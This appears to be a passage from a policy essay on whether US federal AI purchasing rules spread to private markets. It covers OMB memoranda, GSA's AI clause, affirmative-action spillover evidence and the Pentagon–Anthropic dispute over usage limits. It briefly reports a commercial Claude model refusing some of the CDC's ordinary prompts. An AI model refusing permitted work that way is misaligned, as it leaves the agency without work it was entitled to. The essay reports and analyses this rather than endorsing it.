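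*Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), a Census Bureau working paper, poses a more serious challenge. It applied a design based on Miller's to data from 2000 to 2014 and found that winning a contract had no effect on hiring or on the makeup of the workforce for any minority group. Neither the written plan nor randomly assigned audits made a difference. The paper attributes this to weak enforcement.

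Both studies may be right about their own periods, since most of Miller's data come from before 2000 and his results for contracts that ended before 1998 are nearly the same as his overall results. But enforcement was never strict. Officials reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004, and by 2001 the government had barred only 43 companies from contracting. Miller did find larger effects at firms with several workplaces, which were more likely to face an audit. Weak enforcement of purchasing rules also makes spillover less likely, because a firm that never changes its hiring has no new habits to keep when the contract ends.

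### Whose habits an AI rule would change

Miller's result is encouraging in one respect. Careful hiring lasted even though it takes staff time with every applicant and a firm can abandon it at any time. Human review of AI decisions has the same two drawbacks, but they need not by themselves prevent it from lasting.

But the contractors Miller studied did the hiring themselves. Under OMB's AI rules, the vendor supplies the software and the agency's caseworkers review the decisions. Any habit of reading files properly would develop among the caseworkers, while the vendor would learn only how to build an approval screen. The private insurer, which never had a government contract, would learn nothing from either unless it hired one of the caseworkers.

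A closer match would be a firm that assesses disability claims for both a government agency and private insurers. If the agency required the firm's staff to read each file before accepting an AI recommendation, the firm might train its reviewers once and use them for all its clients. It might also find that careful review saved money on disputed claims. The final GSA clause generally doesn't cover this kind of contractor's internal AI, so the agency would have to write the requirement itself.

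The persistence Miller found was also within individual firms. He did not show that a contractor's competitors or customers adopted its hiring methods. The California study has evidence of spread between organizations, which required a shared standard and a supply of trained people.

### When the government drops a rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on January 21, 2025, according to Hinshaw's *How Employers Will Be Impacted by President Trump's Executive Order*. The revocation could allow a new test of Miller's result, because every contractor lost its duty under the order on the same day, but most of the evidence so far is about what large companies disclose.

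The Conference Board, a business research group, found that use of the term "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in S&P 500 companies' main annual filings fell by 68% between 2024 and 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The share of these companies that disclosed how many women sat on their boards fell from 91% to 60%, according to Axios' *How many women on the board?* (2025). A company can delete a word from its annual report without changing how it hires, and many S&P 500 companies may never have been subject to the order.

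Executive pay is more closely linked to what companies do, since a bonus gives managers a reason to act. According to IR Impact's *Use of the word 'diversity' in corporate disclosures drops sharply in 2025* (2026), the share of the 100 largest companies that tied executive pay to diversity goals fell from 83% in 2023 to 45% in 2025. But the decline was in its third year by 2025, so the revocation cannot have started it.

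The 1792 Exchange, a group that campaigns against DEI, rates the 100 largest companies that do business with the federal government. In a 2026 article for The Washington Times, it complained that many had scaled back their DEI programs less than they appeared to have. If that is right, it fits Miller's finding that practices continue after the duty ends. However, the group has an interest in finding hidden programs, and a company can keep a program without continuing to hire differently.

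The revocation also differs from the events Miller studied. The firms in his study left the program one at a time, and nobody discouraged them from keeping their new methods. Since 2025, contractors have faced new certification requirements and a greater risk of liability for false claims, according to *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*, an article from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. In March 2026 the president signed a further order against what he called DEI discrimination by contractors. According to LDF's *Explainer on Federal Contractors EO* (2026), agencies had to put the order's terms into new contracts of $15,000 or more from April 27 and into existing contracts by July 24. If contractors' hiring now changes, researchers will struggle to separate the effect of losing the old duty from the effect of the new requirements. The effects Miller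 found also built up over five years, and fewer than two years have passed since the revocation.

The old rule's wording may stay in contracts after firms stop following it. When the Labor Department repealed the regulations under Executive Order 11246, the law firm Clark Hill warned contractors in *Federal Contractors Gain Some Compliance Relief as DOL Eliminates EO 11246 Regulations* not to assume that the repeal had removed the order's language from existing contracts. A researcher who found that language in a subcontract between two private firms could mistake it for evidence that they still followed the rule.

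Government rules can also weaken practices at private firms. In *Regulatory Spillover and Workplace Racial Inequality*, Zhang (2022) studied nine states that had banned affirmative action in public universities and state government since the 1990s. The analysis covered 11,311 firms from 1985 to 2015. The bans did not apply to private firms, but after a ban, growth in the proportion of Black managers slowed by more than half at workplaces of firms headquartered in the state. The slowdown was mostly in firms with politically conservative chief executives. Zhang suggests that the bans made executives who already doubted affirmative action feel permitted to do less.

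Like OMB's use memorandum, the statewide bans on affirmative action applied only to public bodies, though they were not purchasing rules. By the same reasoning, an insurer that already wanted to stop telling customers about its use of AI might feel freer to do so because OMB no longer requires agencies to notify people. But the insurer's executives would first have to know that OMB had dropped this requirement, and a deleted paragraph in a memorandum is much easier to miss than a statewide ban on affirmative action.

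Whether a change lasts may depend on what sustained it. *What Happens to Contractors After States Ban Affirmative Action?* (2026) reports that minority- and women-owned contractors gradually cut staff after states ended affirmative action in contracting, though they were no more likely to close than other businesses. They presumably lost sales that the preferences had brought them. Miller's firms, by contrast, seem to have kept something that was useful to them in its own right. An AI vendor that maintains an approval step only to win government orders is more like the contractors that lost their preferences.

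### Cars, computers and cloud services

Governments have also used purchasing to promote particular technologies. The evidence on these cases is less detailed, but they help show which kinds of features spread to private markets.

Flex-fuel cars run on either gasoline or ethanol. Drivers have little reason to buy one if no local station sells ethanol, and stations have little reason to sell ethanol if few local drivers own such cars. Simcoe and Toffel cite a study by Corts (2010), which found that government purchases of flex-fuel vehicles led more local filling stations to supply ethanol. This gave more private drivers the option of buying ethanol, but the number of stations doesn't measure how much they bought, since their cars could still run on gasoline.

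Energy Star is a label for electronics and other products that use less power. Simcoe and Toffel cite Siemens (2003) as suggesting that a preference for the label in government computer purchases led to more innovation in energy-efficient electronics. This is plausible, because a manufacturer can sell a more efficient computer to anyone. Private buyers get a lower electricity bill without doing anything differently, so few would switch the power-saving feature off.

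Cloud security is the clearest case of vendors keeping separate products for government and business customers. One example is the government edition of Claude, which has a FedRAMP security authorization. The business edition may be just as secure, since a company may use many of the same protections in both.

### Which case is most like human control

The cases differ in four ways that affect whether private customers would adopt a feature and keep it.

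| Case | Can buyers see it? | Can someone certify it? | Does it take time on every decision? | Can the user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEED building | Yes, by its plaque | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Contractors' hiring methods | Rarely | Officials can review them | Yes | Yes |
| Flex-fuel car | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by buying gasoline |
| Energy Star computer | Yes, by its label | Yes | No | Partly |
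| FedRAMP authorization | Yes | Yes | Little | No |
| Approval step for AI decisions | In a demonstration | The step, but hardly the review | Yes | Usually |

Among these cases, contractors' hiring methods are the closest match to human review of AI decisions, because both depend on what staff do each day and outsiders can't easily see either. The evidence on hiring methods is also the most contradictory, which casts some doubt on the fifth premise.

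The technical parts of human control are more likely to spread to private products than the habit of reading the file before approving a decision. An audit trail is more like an Energy Star computer, because it runs in the background and the buyer may find it useful when a customer complains. A tested off switch could earn a certificate, which a hospital or insurer could ask to see.

### Signs of spillover from the AI rules

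Direct evidence that AI purchasing rules have spread could include a vendor changing a commercial product to meet federal terms, a private company copying OMB's wording into its contracts or vendor questionnaires, or a state applying the high-impact category to private firms. OMB's memoranda, the agencies' inventories, GSA's clause and law firms' commentary on it contain no clear example of any of these. But those documents deal with what agencies and contractors must do, so they would be unlikely to record a change at a private insurer. Finding one would require searching commercial contracts, product manuals and state laws, so the lack of examples here is only weak evidence against spillover.

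Friedler and Selbst come closest to claiming a wider influence. They call the OMB memoranda "an important anchoring step" for broader AI policy as well as for the government's own use of AI, mainly because so much of the memoranda's structure survived the change of administration in 2025. That survival is good evidence that a new administration found the structure useful for running agencies, but not that any private company adopted it.

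The history of the memoranda also shows why borrowed wording can be hard to trace. The 2024 memorandum required agencies to provide "timely human consideration" through a "fallback and escalation system". Both phrases came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an earlier White House white paper that drew on a decade of work by advocacy groups, academics and companies. If a bank's contract with a software vendor uses the same words, the bank's lawyers may have taken them from the white paper rather than the memorandum.

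A state law with a special category for risky AI would also be ambiguous, because the legislature could have copied either OMB or the EU. Friedler and Selbst note that AI laws around the world are converging on regulating risk, and that OMB's single high-impact category resembles the EU's high-risk category. More distinctive wording would be better evidence of OMB's influence, such as a rule for private employers that applied when an AI output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Drafting records that cited OMB would be better still.

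A commercial product may meet GSA's clause without having changed in response to it. The clause requires only "commercially reasonable" means of oversight, so a vendor that already offers business customers an approval step can offer the same one to an agency.

It is also early to look for effects on private markets. The acquisition memorandum has applied to new solicitations only since late 2025, and GSA's clause is newer. The California study counted effects over several years, and vendors' private customers often stay on old contracts.

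A study of AI vendors could use the same design as the California research. A researcher would pair vendors that sell to federal agencies with similar vendors that do not, then compare the approval steps in their commercial products before and after the federal terms applied. Old manuals and archived versions of the software might show the earlier default settings. To learn what reviewers did, the researcher would need logs that private companies had kept and were willing to share.

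## When the government asks vendors for fewer limits

A purchasing rule can remove limits on delegation as well as add them. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic stop forbidding two uses of its Claude models. One was lethal autonomous warfare, roughly the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding. In this dispute the vendor demanded human control, whereas the first premise assumes that the government does. The government used its purchasing power to get the vendor to drop that demand.

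### The two limits

Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Their usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the policy always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used the models and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. The department did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

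That fall, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering that all the department's contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" wording within 180 days. He also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads this as covering both contract terms and refusals that vendors build into their models.

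On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" but gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would treat the company as a danger to national security and designate it a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

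Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The department excluded Anthropic under two statutes that define supply chain risk differently, and the company challenged its exclusion under each in a different court. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while Section 4713 of Title 41 refers to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

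In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic lacked the access to do this. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about new contract wording, writing that "we are very close here".

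The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other statute on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He read the statute as not requiring a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the statute covered, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

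The majority's reading could affect other vendors' safeguards. A company that trains its model to wait for a person before taking an irreversible step is also limiting what its product will do. An agency would still have to find that excluding the product was necessary for national security, so the risk is low for a vendor of benefits software, but a vendor of military software has more reason to ask before adding such a safeguard.

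Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

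For now, the Defense Department and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's work. Formosa Deportiva reported that Judge Lin's ruling against the government was still in effect when the appeals court decided the other case.

### Who should decide

One argument for the government is that vendors who add their own limits to those in the law are making public policy without a mandate, because voters can remove a president who lets machines choose targets but not a software company's chief executive. A more practical argument is that soldiers need to know before an operation what their tools will do. A department with eight suppliers could face eight different sets of restrictions. Michael claimed in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role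 in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if an exception did require a phone call, the answer could come too late in combat.

Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, but Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. Anthropic did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A parachute maker may likewise refuse to sell a parachute for a load it expects to tear the fabric. The buyer can still go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from.

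The argument from reliability works better for weapons than for surveillance, because tests could show that a later model was reliable enough to use in a weapon. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to help make such systems more reliable and that the department had not accepted. On surveillance, Anthropic argued partly that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but Congress has a better claim than a vendor to judge what the law should forbid.

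The two positions are partly compatible, since a government can insist on buying AI without restrictions and a company can decline to sell it. Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its vendors, but she objected to the penalties it imposed after Anthropic refused.

### What military policy requires of a person

The department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander's judgment about where and when to activate a weapon could be enough. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need.

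The word "appropriate" is about as flexible as "suitable" in OMB's use memorandum, which excludes national security systems. According to WFMD, department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement". Human involvement could mean approving each strike or only launching the weapon.

The three texts restrict the department in different ways.

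| Text | Limit on autonomous weapons | Who interprets it first | How the vendor could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | No lethal autonomous warfare | Both parties to the contract | Under the contract only |
| OpenAI's agreement | Lawful use, with limits that refer to law and department policy | The department | Under the contract, and through technical safeguards it controls |
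| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgment | The department | Not at all |

The word "lawful" adds little restriction to the directive. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* points out that only a few statutes limit which weapons the military may use, such as the ban on chemical and biological weapons, and that none is relevant to AI. Most of the protection therefore comes from a policy the department can rewrite. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limit. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, compared the published wording with Supreme Court precedent and concluded that OpenAI appears to be wrong.

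Anthropic's limit also left the department a lot of discretion. Claude reportedly generated proposed targets in the US campaign against Iran, through a system made by the contractor Palantir. If an officer approves each target, nobody has breached a ban on fully autonomous weapons. But an officer with an hour to review 150 proposed targets has 24 seconds for each, less than the caseworker's 2 minutes and 20 seconds per file.

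### The ban on refusals in GSA's draft

On March 6, a week after the president's order against Anthropic, GSA proposed similar terms for civilian purchases. Its draft clause would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting commercial terms, as the law firm Baker Botts explained. Those included terms of service the government had already accepted, LexBlog noted. The draft also prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

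There was a reasonable case for some rule of this kind. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Filters that make sense for the general public can interfere with a disease agency's ordinary work. Anthropic and its partners then arranged for the agency to use the model in a way that fit the agency's mission, so it did not need a ban on refusals in this case.

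The ban could also have removed safeguards that keep a person in control. Suppose a vendor designs its benefits software not to recommend stopping a payment until a caseworker has opened the medical file. Because no law requires this, a manager with a backlog could have called it a discretionary policy and told the vendor to remove it. The vendor could have replied that it was a means of human oversight, which the same draft required, and it is unclear who would have won.

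GSA removed the ban on refusals in June and pulled back from the broad license, as Mondaq reported. Neither provision is known to have returned in the September clause. The vendor in the example could therefore keep its safeguard, but GSA did not give vendors a right to keep such limits, and an agency's own order could still call for software without them.

### The order against "woke AI"

The government has also used purchasing rules to influence what AI systems write. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on preventing "woke AI" in the federal government. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, OMB told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to require compliance in their contracts. GSA's March draft included the same principles, and LexBlog found the draft's requirements for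 evaluating a model and correcting violations ambiguous.

A political slant may come from training, so a developer that retrained a shared model to satisfy agencies would change its answers for private customers too. But developers can also influence a model's answers with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can differ between customers. The order lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing this prompt, so they may not have to change the model.

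It is unclear whether any developer changed its commercial models because of the order. A measured shift in the models' answers would not prove that the order caused it, since companies with customers of every political view have their own reasons to avoid a slant. Internal records linking a change in training to the federal terms would be better evidence.

### Whether private customers got looser limits

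If purchasing rules spread to private markets, looser limits could spread as well as safeguards. The military cases suggest that vendors can loosen limits in a separate military edition and keep the safeguards in their commercial one. Anthropic allowed the Defense Department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations without changing its commercial policy to match. By May 1, 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their AI on the department's classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). A company can accept that term for a classified network without changing its public product.

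Hegseth tried to reach the private market more directly by announcing that companies doing business with the military were barred from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A firm that sold boots to the army would have had to stop using Claude for payroll. Anthropic replied that he had no legal authority to do this, and Judge Lin later agreed. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld covers only work for the department.

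A threat can affect private customers while the case is pending, even if a court later strikes it down. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That was the company's own estimate, made while seeking urgent help from the court. Another vendor could reasonably conclude that refusing the department is expensive and decide not to propose its own limits.

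Some of the public reacted in the opposite way. A boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Shares that Anthropic sold to the public in November rose 17% on the first day, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. People may have downloaded Claude because they disliked the government's treatment of the company, and investors may have cared only about its revenue, so none of this shows that private customers wanted human control in their own software. But a vendor with few government sales can evidently refuse a major buyer and keep growing.

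### Tillipman's case against regulation by contract

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues that contracts are the wrong place to settle questions such as when a machine may help choose whom to kill. Statutes come out of public debate and apply to everyone, whereas a contract binds only its parties, who can change it whenever they agree. OpenAI negotiated its deal with the Pentagon in a few days. By March 2, after public criticism, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced amended terms on surveillance in a post on X.

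She also argues that a vendor can do little if the government breaks such a contract. Under an ordinary federal contract, a vendor that objects usually has to keep performing and make a claim later, mostly for money. If the military let a vendor's model direct a strike that the contract forbids, a judge might not read the clause until a year after the strike. Many military AI deals may be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main purchasing regulation and have only the dispute procedures that the parties negotiated. The vendor could terminate the contract if its terms allow, but that would not undo the strike. Tillipman cites press reports that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

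Technical controls could stop a forbidden use before it happens, without waiting for a court to rule. OpenAI says it keeps such controls and involves its own security-cleared staff. Tillipman doubts the controls would survive a serious disagreement, because Hegseth, in his memo, treats a vendor's constraints as obstacles to lawful military use. Altman told employees he expected at least one competitor to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

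The Anthropic dispute supports most of this. The company had a written limit but could not observe or prevent a breach, and the limit lasted only until the department objected to it. Both courts ruled only on whether the government had lawfully excluded a vendor, so the lawsuits left open how much judgment a person must exercise before an attack. Even if Anthropic wins its rehearing, the department can still buy from the eight companies that accepted its terms.

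Her argument applies less well to GSA's clause. GSA published its drafts, took comments and dropped the ban on refusals, so a standard clause can at least go through a public process, unlike a private negotiation. The change is not very durable, because GSA could reintroduce the ban through another class deviation.

Legislation would bring public debate and a more lasting rule, but it would not necessarily require more human control. Congress could pass a law requiring vendors to permit any lawful use, and the D.C. Circuit relied on the broad wording of an existing statute to uphold Anthropic's exclusion.

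Tillipman's criticism also depends on whom the contract is meant to restrain. A clause on human control is much easier to enforce when the buyer wants it. A benefits agency that wants a hold button in its software can suspend the system or withhold payment if the vendor fails to supply one. Anthropic, by contrast, was trying to restrain its customer, which could direct changes to the work, end the contract and label the company a security risk.

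## Making rules without legislation or public attention

A rule has low visibility if it is made without a legislative vote and with little press or public attention. The US rules on buying and using AI only partly fit this definition. Congress ordered OMB to write its memorandum, OMB took public comments on the first version, and GSA narrowed its clause twice in response to protest. But Congress never voted on what a caseworker must do before a benefit stops, and the people who followed the drafting were mostly contractors, lawyers and a few advocacy groups.

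### What Congress voted on

The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to write guidance for agencies, with public input, and to guard against bias and "any unintended consequences" of government AI. OMB still had not written the guidance in 2022, when the Advancing American AI Act repeated the requirement and directed OMB to draw on the principles in an executive order that President Trump had signed late in his first term. Congress passed both acts inside much larger bills, the first in a year-end spending package and the second in the annual defense bill, so few members can have voted with AI mainly in mind.

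Congress had already called for guidance, and President Biden added the requirement that it include a role for people. In October 2023, he ordered OMB to write minimum practices and listed several to include where appropriate, among them "human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions made using AI", as Friedler and Selbst recount.

OMB released a 26-page draft for public comment two days after that order, so its staff must have started writing well before. President Trump's order of January 23, 2025, gave OMB 60 days to revise the memorandum, and OMB issued the replacement after 70. The replacement had no known comment period. The public could therefore comment on the duty to notify people of adverse decisions when OMB proposed it, but apparently not when OMB removed it.

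### How GSA's clause became public

GSA posted its first draft on the evening of March 6, 2026, on a web page for firms that hold Schedule contracts. Subscribers got an automated email, but GSA appears to have made no other announcement, according to FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*. The Financial Times reported on the document the same day. Jennifer Aubel, a consultant with nearly 20 years' experience of GSA contracts, told FedScoop she had never seen a change of this size introduced in this way. The draft would have given contractors 60 days to adopt the clause instead of the usual 90.

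Industry objected to the procedure as well as the content. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) lists GSA's "reliance on informal rulemaking" among the main criticisms. On March 19, a day before comments were due, GSA extended the deadline by two weeks (Mondaq, 2026).

| Release | Where GSA published it | Time to comment | Known response |
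|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Contractors' web page and automated email | 2 weeks, extended to 4 | Industry protest |
| June 17 | Federal Register | Nearly 7 weeks | More than 75 comments and a public listening session |
| September 28 | Purchasing website, as a class deviation | None before contracting officers could use it | Relief from some earlier commenters, with reservations |

The procedure improved a lot between March and June. The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, emailed its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) to a GSA contract specialist, and FedScoop could not establish whether GSA would make such comments public. The same group, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, submitted its second set, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), through the government's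 public comment website. In Federal News Network's *GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs* (2026), an industry executive credited GSA with changing "the process itself".

ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026), which relied on another outlet's report, says that according to GSA's memorandum, the agency approved the section on language models in July, before comments closed on August 3. But the September text has changes that respond to the summer's comments, so a July approval cannot have settled the final wording.

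### Who took part

The 75 or so comments came from several kinds of groups, though no public breakdown by type is known. The companies included Nvidia and Palantir, which wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The trade groups included the contractors' coalition and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026). Four advocacy groups wrote a joint letter: the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

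At least one academic, Jessica Tillipman, seems to have influenced the text. At the listening session, she proposed three questions for deciding which records of the government's AI use deserve protection. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) notes that GSA's final definition of "government usage context" uses nearly the same questions. The session was held at George Washington University's law school on July 14, according to FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026).

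Press accounts of the comments mostly describe disputes over political neutrality, data, foreign components and commercial terms. The "unbiased AI principles" were a key concern even for the four advocacy groups. The clause as a whole was quite visible, at least to specialists, but its sentence on human oversight attracted little reported attention, although GSA weakened it during drafting.

The clause also drew attention because GSA released the first draft during the dispute with Anthropic. A dull clause released at a quieter time might have attracted much less notice.

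A rule that gets little public attention is easier to issue, but it may also be less likely to spread. An insurer's customers won't ask for a safeguard they have never heard of, and neither will the insurer if its lawyers don't follow federal purchasing. Vendors and procurement specialists do follow it, so they are the most likely to carry the wording elsewhere. Tillipman expects other agencies to copy GSA's text because, as she told FedScoop, once people see a template "they tend to follow it".

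### Why the second memorandum kept the structure of the first

The sixth premise is that the rules last. The best evidence is that a new administration, hostile to much of its predecessor's AI policy, rewrote OMB's memorandum but kept the chief AI officers, the inventories, the definition of AI and the rule that an agency must apply the minimum practices or stop using the system.

Friedler and Selbst explain this mainly by the needs of a large government. Without common steps to follow, each agency head would have to work out alone how to turn broad principles into jobs, reports and tests. OMB could not write a separate rule for each of more than 2,000 AI uses, and its one technical office could not supervise them all. So it needed general steps that it could check without knowing much about medicine or policing. Any administration would face the same problem.

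Existing legal requirements also made continuity more likely. The two statutes still required guidance, and neither Biden nor Trump had rescinded Trump's first-term order setting principles for government use of AI. Agencies had already named officials and built inventories to comply with that order.

Some of the people were the same too. Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in the first Trump administration and directs the White House science office in the second. Lynne Parker worked on AI policy in that office under Trump, then Biden, then Trump again. OMB's staff had already taken the first memorandum through public comment and would not have wanted to repeat the process. Friedler and Selbst put these points in a footnote because they consider the structural reasons more important, but one change of administration is not enough to tell whether those reasons or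 the people involved explain the continuity. Trump, who kept the structure in 2025, had also started the policy in 2020, so a president with no such connection to it would be a harder test of the structural explanation.

The structural explanation also accounts for the form of the rules better than for their provisions on human control. The government needs some way to turn principles into practice, but Friedler and Selbst themselves point out that Canada's scored questionnaire would have served the same purpose. So would a memorandum that required agencies to test their software and never mentioned a human reviewer.

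### What proved fragile

OMB removed the parts that directly benefited the people affected, such as notice and a human alternative, along with the words "equity" and "bias". It could not remove civil rights entirely, because Congress had written them into the 2020 act. The two statutes seem to have had no comparable protection for human oversight of high-impact AI, which remained in weaker form because the administration chose to keep it.

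Some cuts are hard to interpret. The memorandum shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and Friedler and Selbst think its drafters wanted a shorter text for its own sake. In 2024, OMB told agencies to show that AI was "better suited" to the task than alternative strategies if they could not measure a system's benefits. In the 2025 text, OMB asks only for a comparison with existing agency processes. An agency could read the change as tidier drafting or as permission to stop considering whether it needs AI at all.

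How well the surviving rules work depends on who enforces them. Veterans Affairs and the Justice Department were working under the same memorandum, but they described risks very differently in the 2024 inventory. Veterans Affairs detailed the risks of a model that identifies veterans at risk of suicide. It worried that clinicians would rely too heavily on the score, so it showed them the factors behind each estimate and gave only general guidelines, leaving them to plan the response themselves. The Justice Department answered "None" when asked for the key risks of each deployed use it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector with well-known accuracy problems.

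Friedler and Selbst conclude that the rules will need willing administrations, pressure from advocacy groups and public attention. That is a serious problem for the claim that purchasing rules can be made without public attention. A rule can be adopted with little notice, but then few people will notice if an agency ignores it or the next president revokes it. A president ended the affirmative action order for contractors with one signature after it had been in force for nearly sixty years.

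GSA's clause is even easier to change, because it is only a class deviation. Many other federal purchasing rules are also class deviations at present, because the government first overhauled its main purchasing regulation through deviations. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Friday Flash 06/26/2026* (2026) reported that the government began the formal stage in June 2026 by publishing 17 sections for public comment. A clause that completes this stage will be harder to remove, since a later administration would normally have to propose the change and take comments.

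### How far the president's purchasing power extends

The president's authority over federal purchasing comes mostly from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The act lets the president set policies he considers necessary to carry it out, and its stated purpose is an economical and efficient purchasing system. In 1979, the D.C. Circuit read this authority broadly when it let President Carter require contractors to follow wage and price standards. The court required a sufficiently close connection between the policy and economy or efficiency.

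President Biden tested the limits of making rules through purchasing in September 2021, with an order that led to a COVID-19 vaccine mandate for contractors' employees. The mandate covered many employees who did no government work but shared a workplace with people who did. Agencies used class deviations to put the mandate into contracts quickly, as GSA later did with its AI clause. GSA threatened to stop Schedule contractors from receiving new orders until they accepted the change, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

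Three federal appeals courts, the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, found that the president had probably exceeded his authority. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the act lets him make the government's purchasing more efficient, but not the contractors' own operations. The Ninth Circuit, however, upheld the mandate. Biden withdrew the order in May 2023, before the Supreme Court ruled, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision because the case was moot. Appeals courts have since disagreed over a minimum wage for contractors' employees.

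A requirement that benefits software include an approval step is much easier to defend than the vaccine mandate, because the government is describing a product it wants to buy, as it would if it specified brakes for a truck. A rule requiring contractors to have a person review every AI decision in their own offices would be closer to the mandate. A rule requiring them to put the approval step into software for private insurers would be even harder to defend, because the government would not be buying that software.

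These cases make it legally risky to use the purchasing statute to control private customers' AI directly, at least in the circuits that ruled against the mandate.

### Whether GSA had to ask the public first

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and take comments, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to contracts. In 1969, an official advisory body recommended ending this exemption so that agencies would hear from the people their rules affect. Congress did not end it, but the Departments of Labor and Agriculture promised in 1971 to take comments anyway (Mulligan and Bamberger, *Procurement as Policy*, 2019). Agriculture revoked its promise in 2013.

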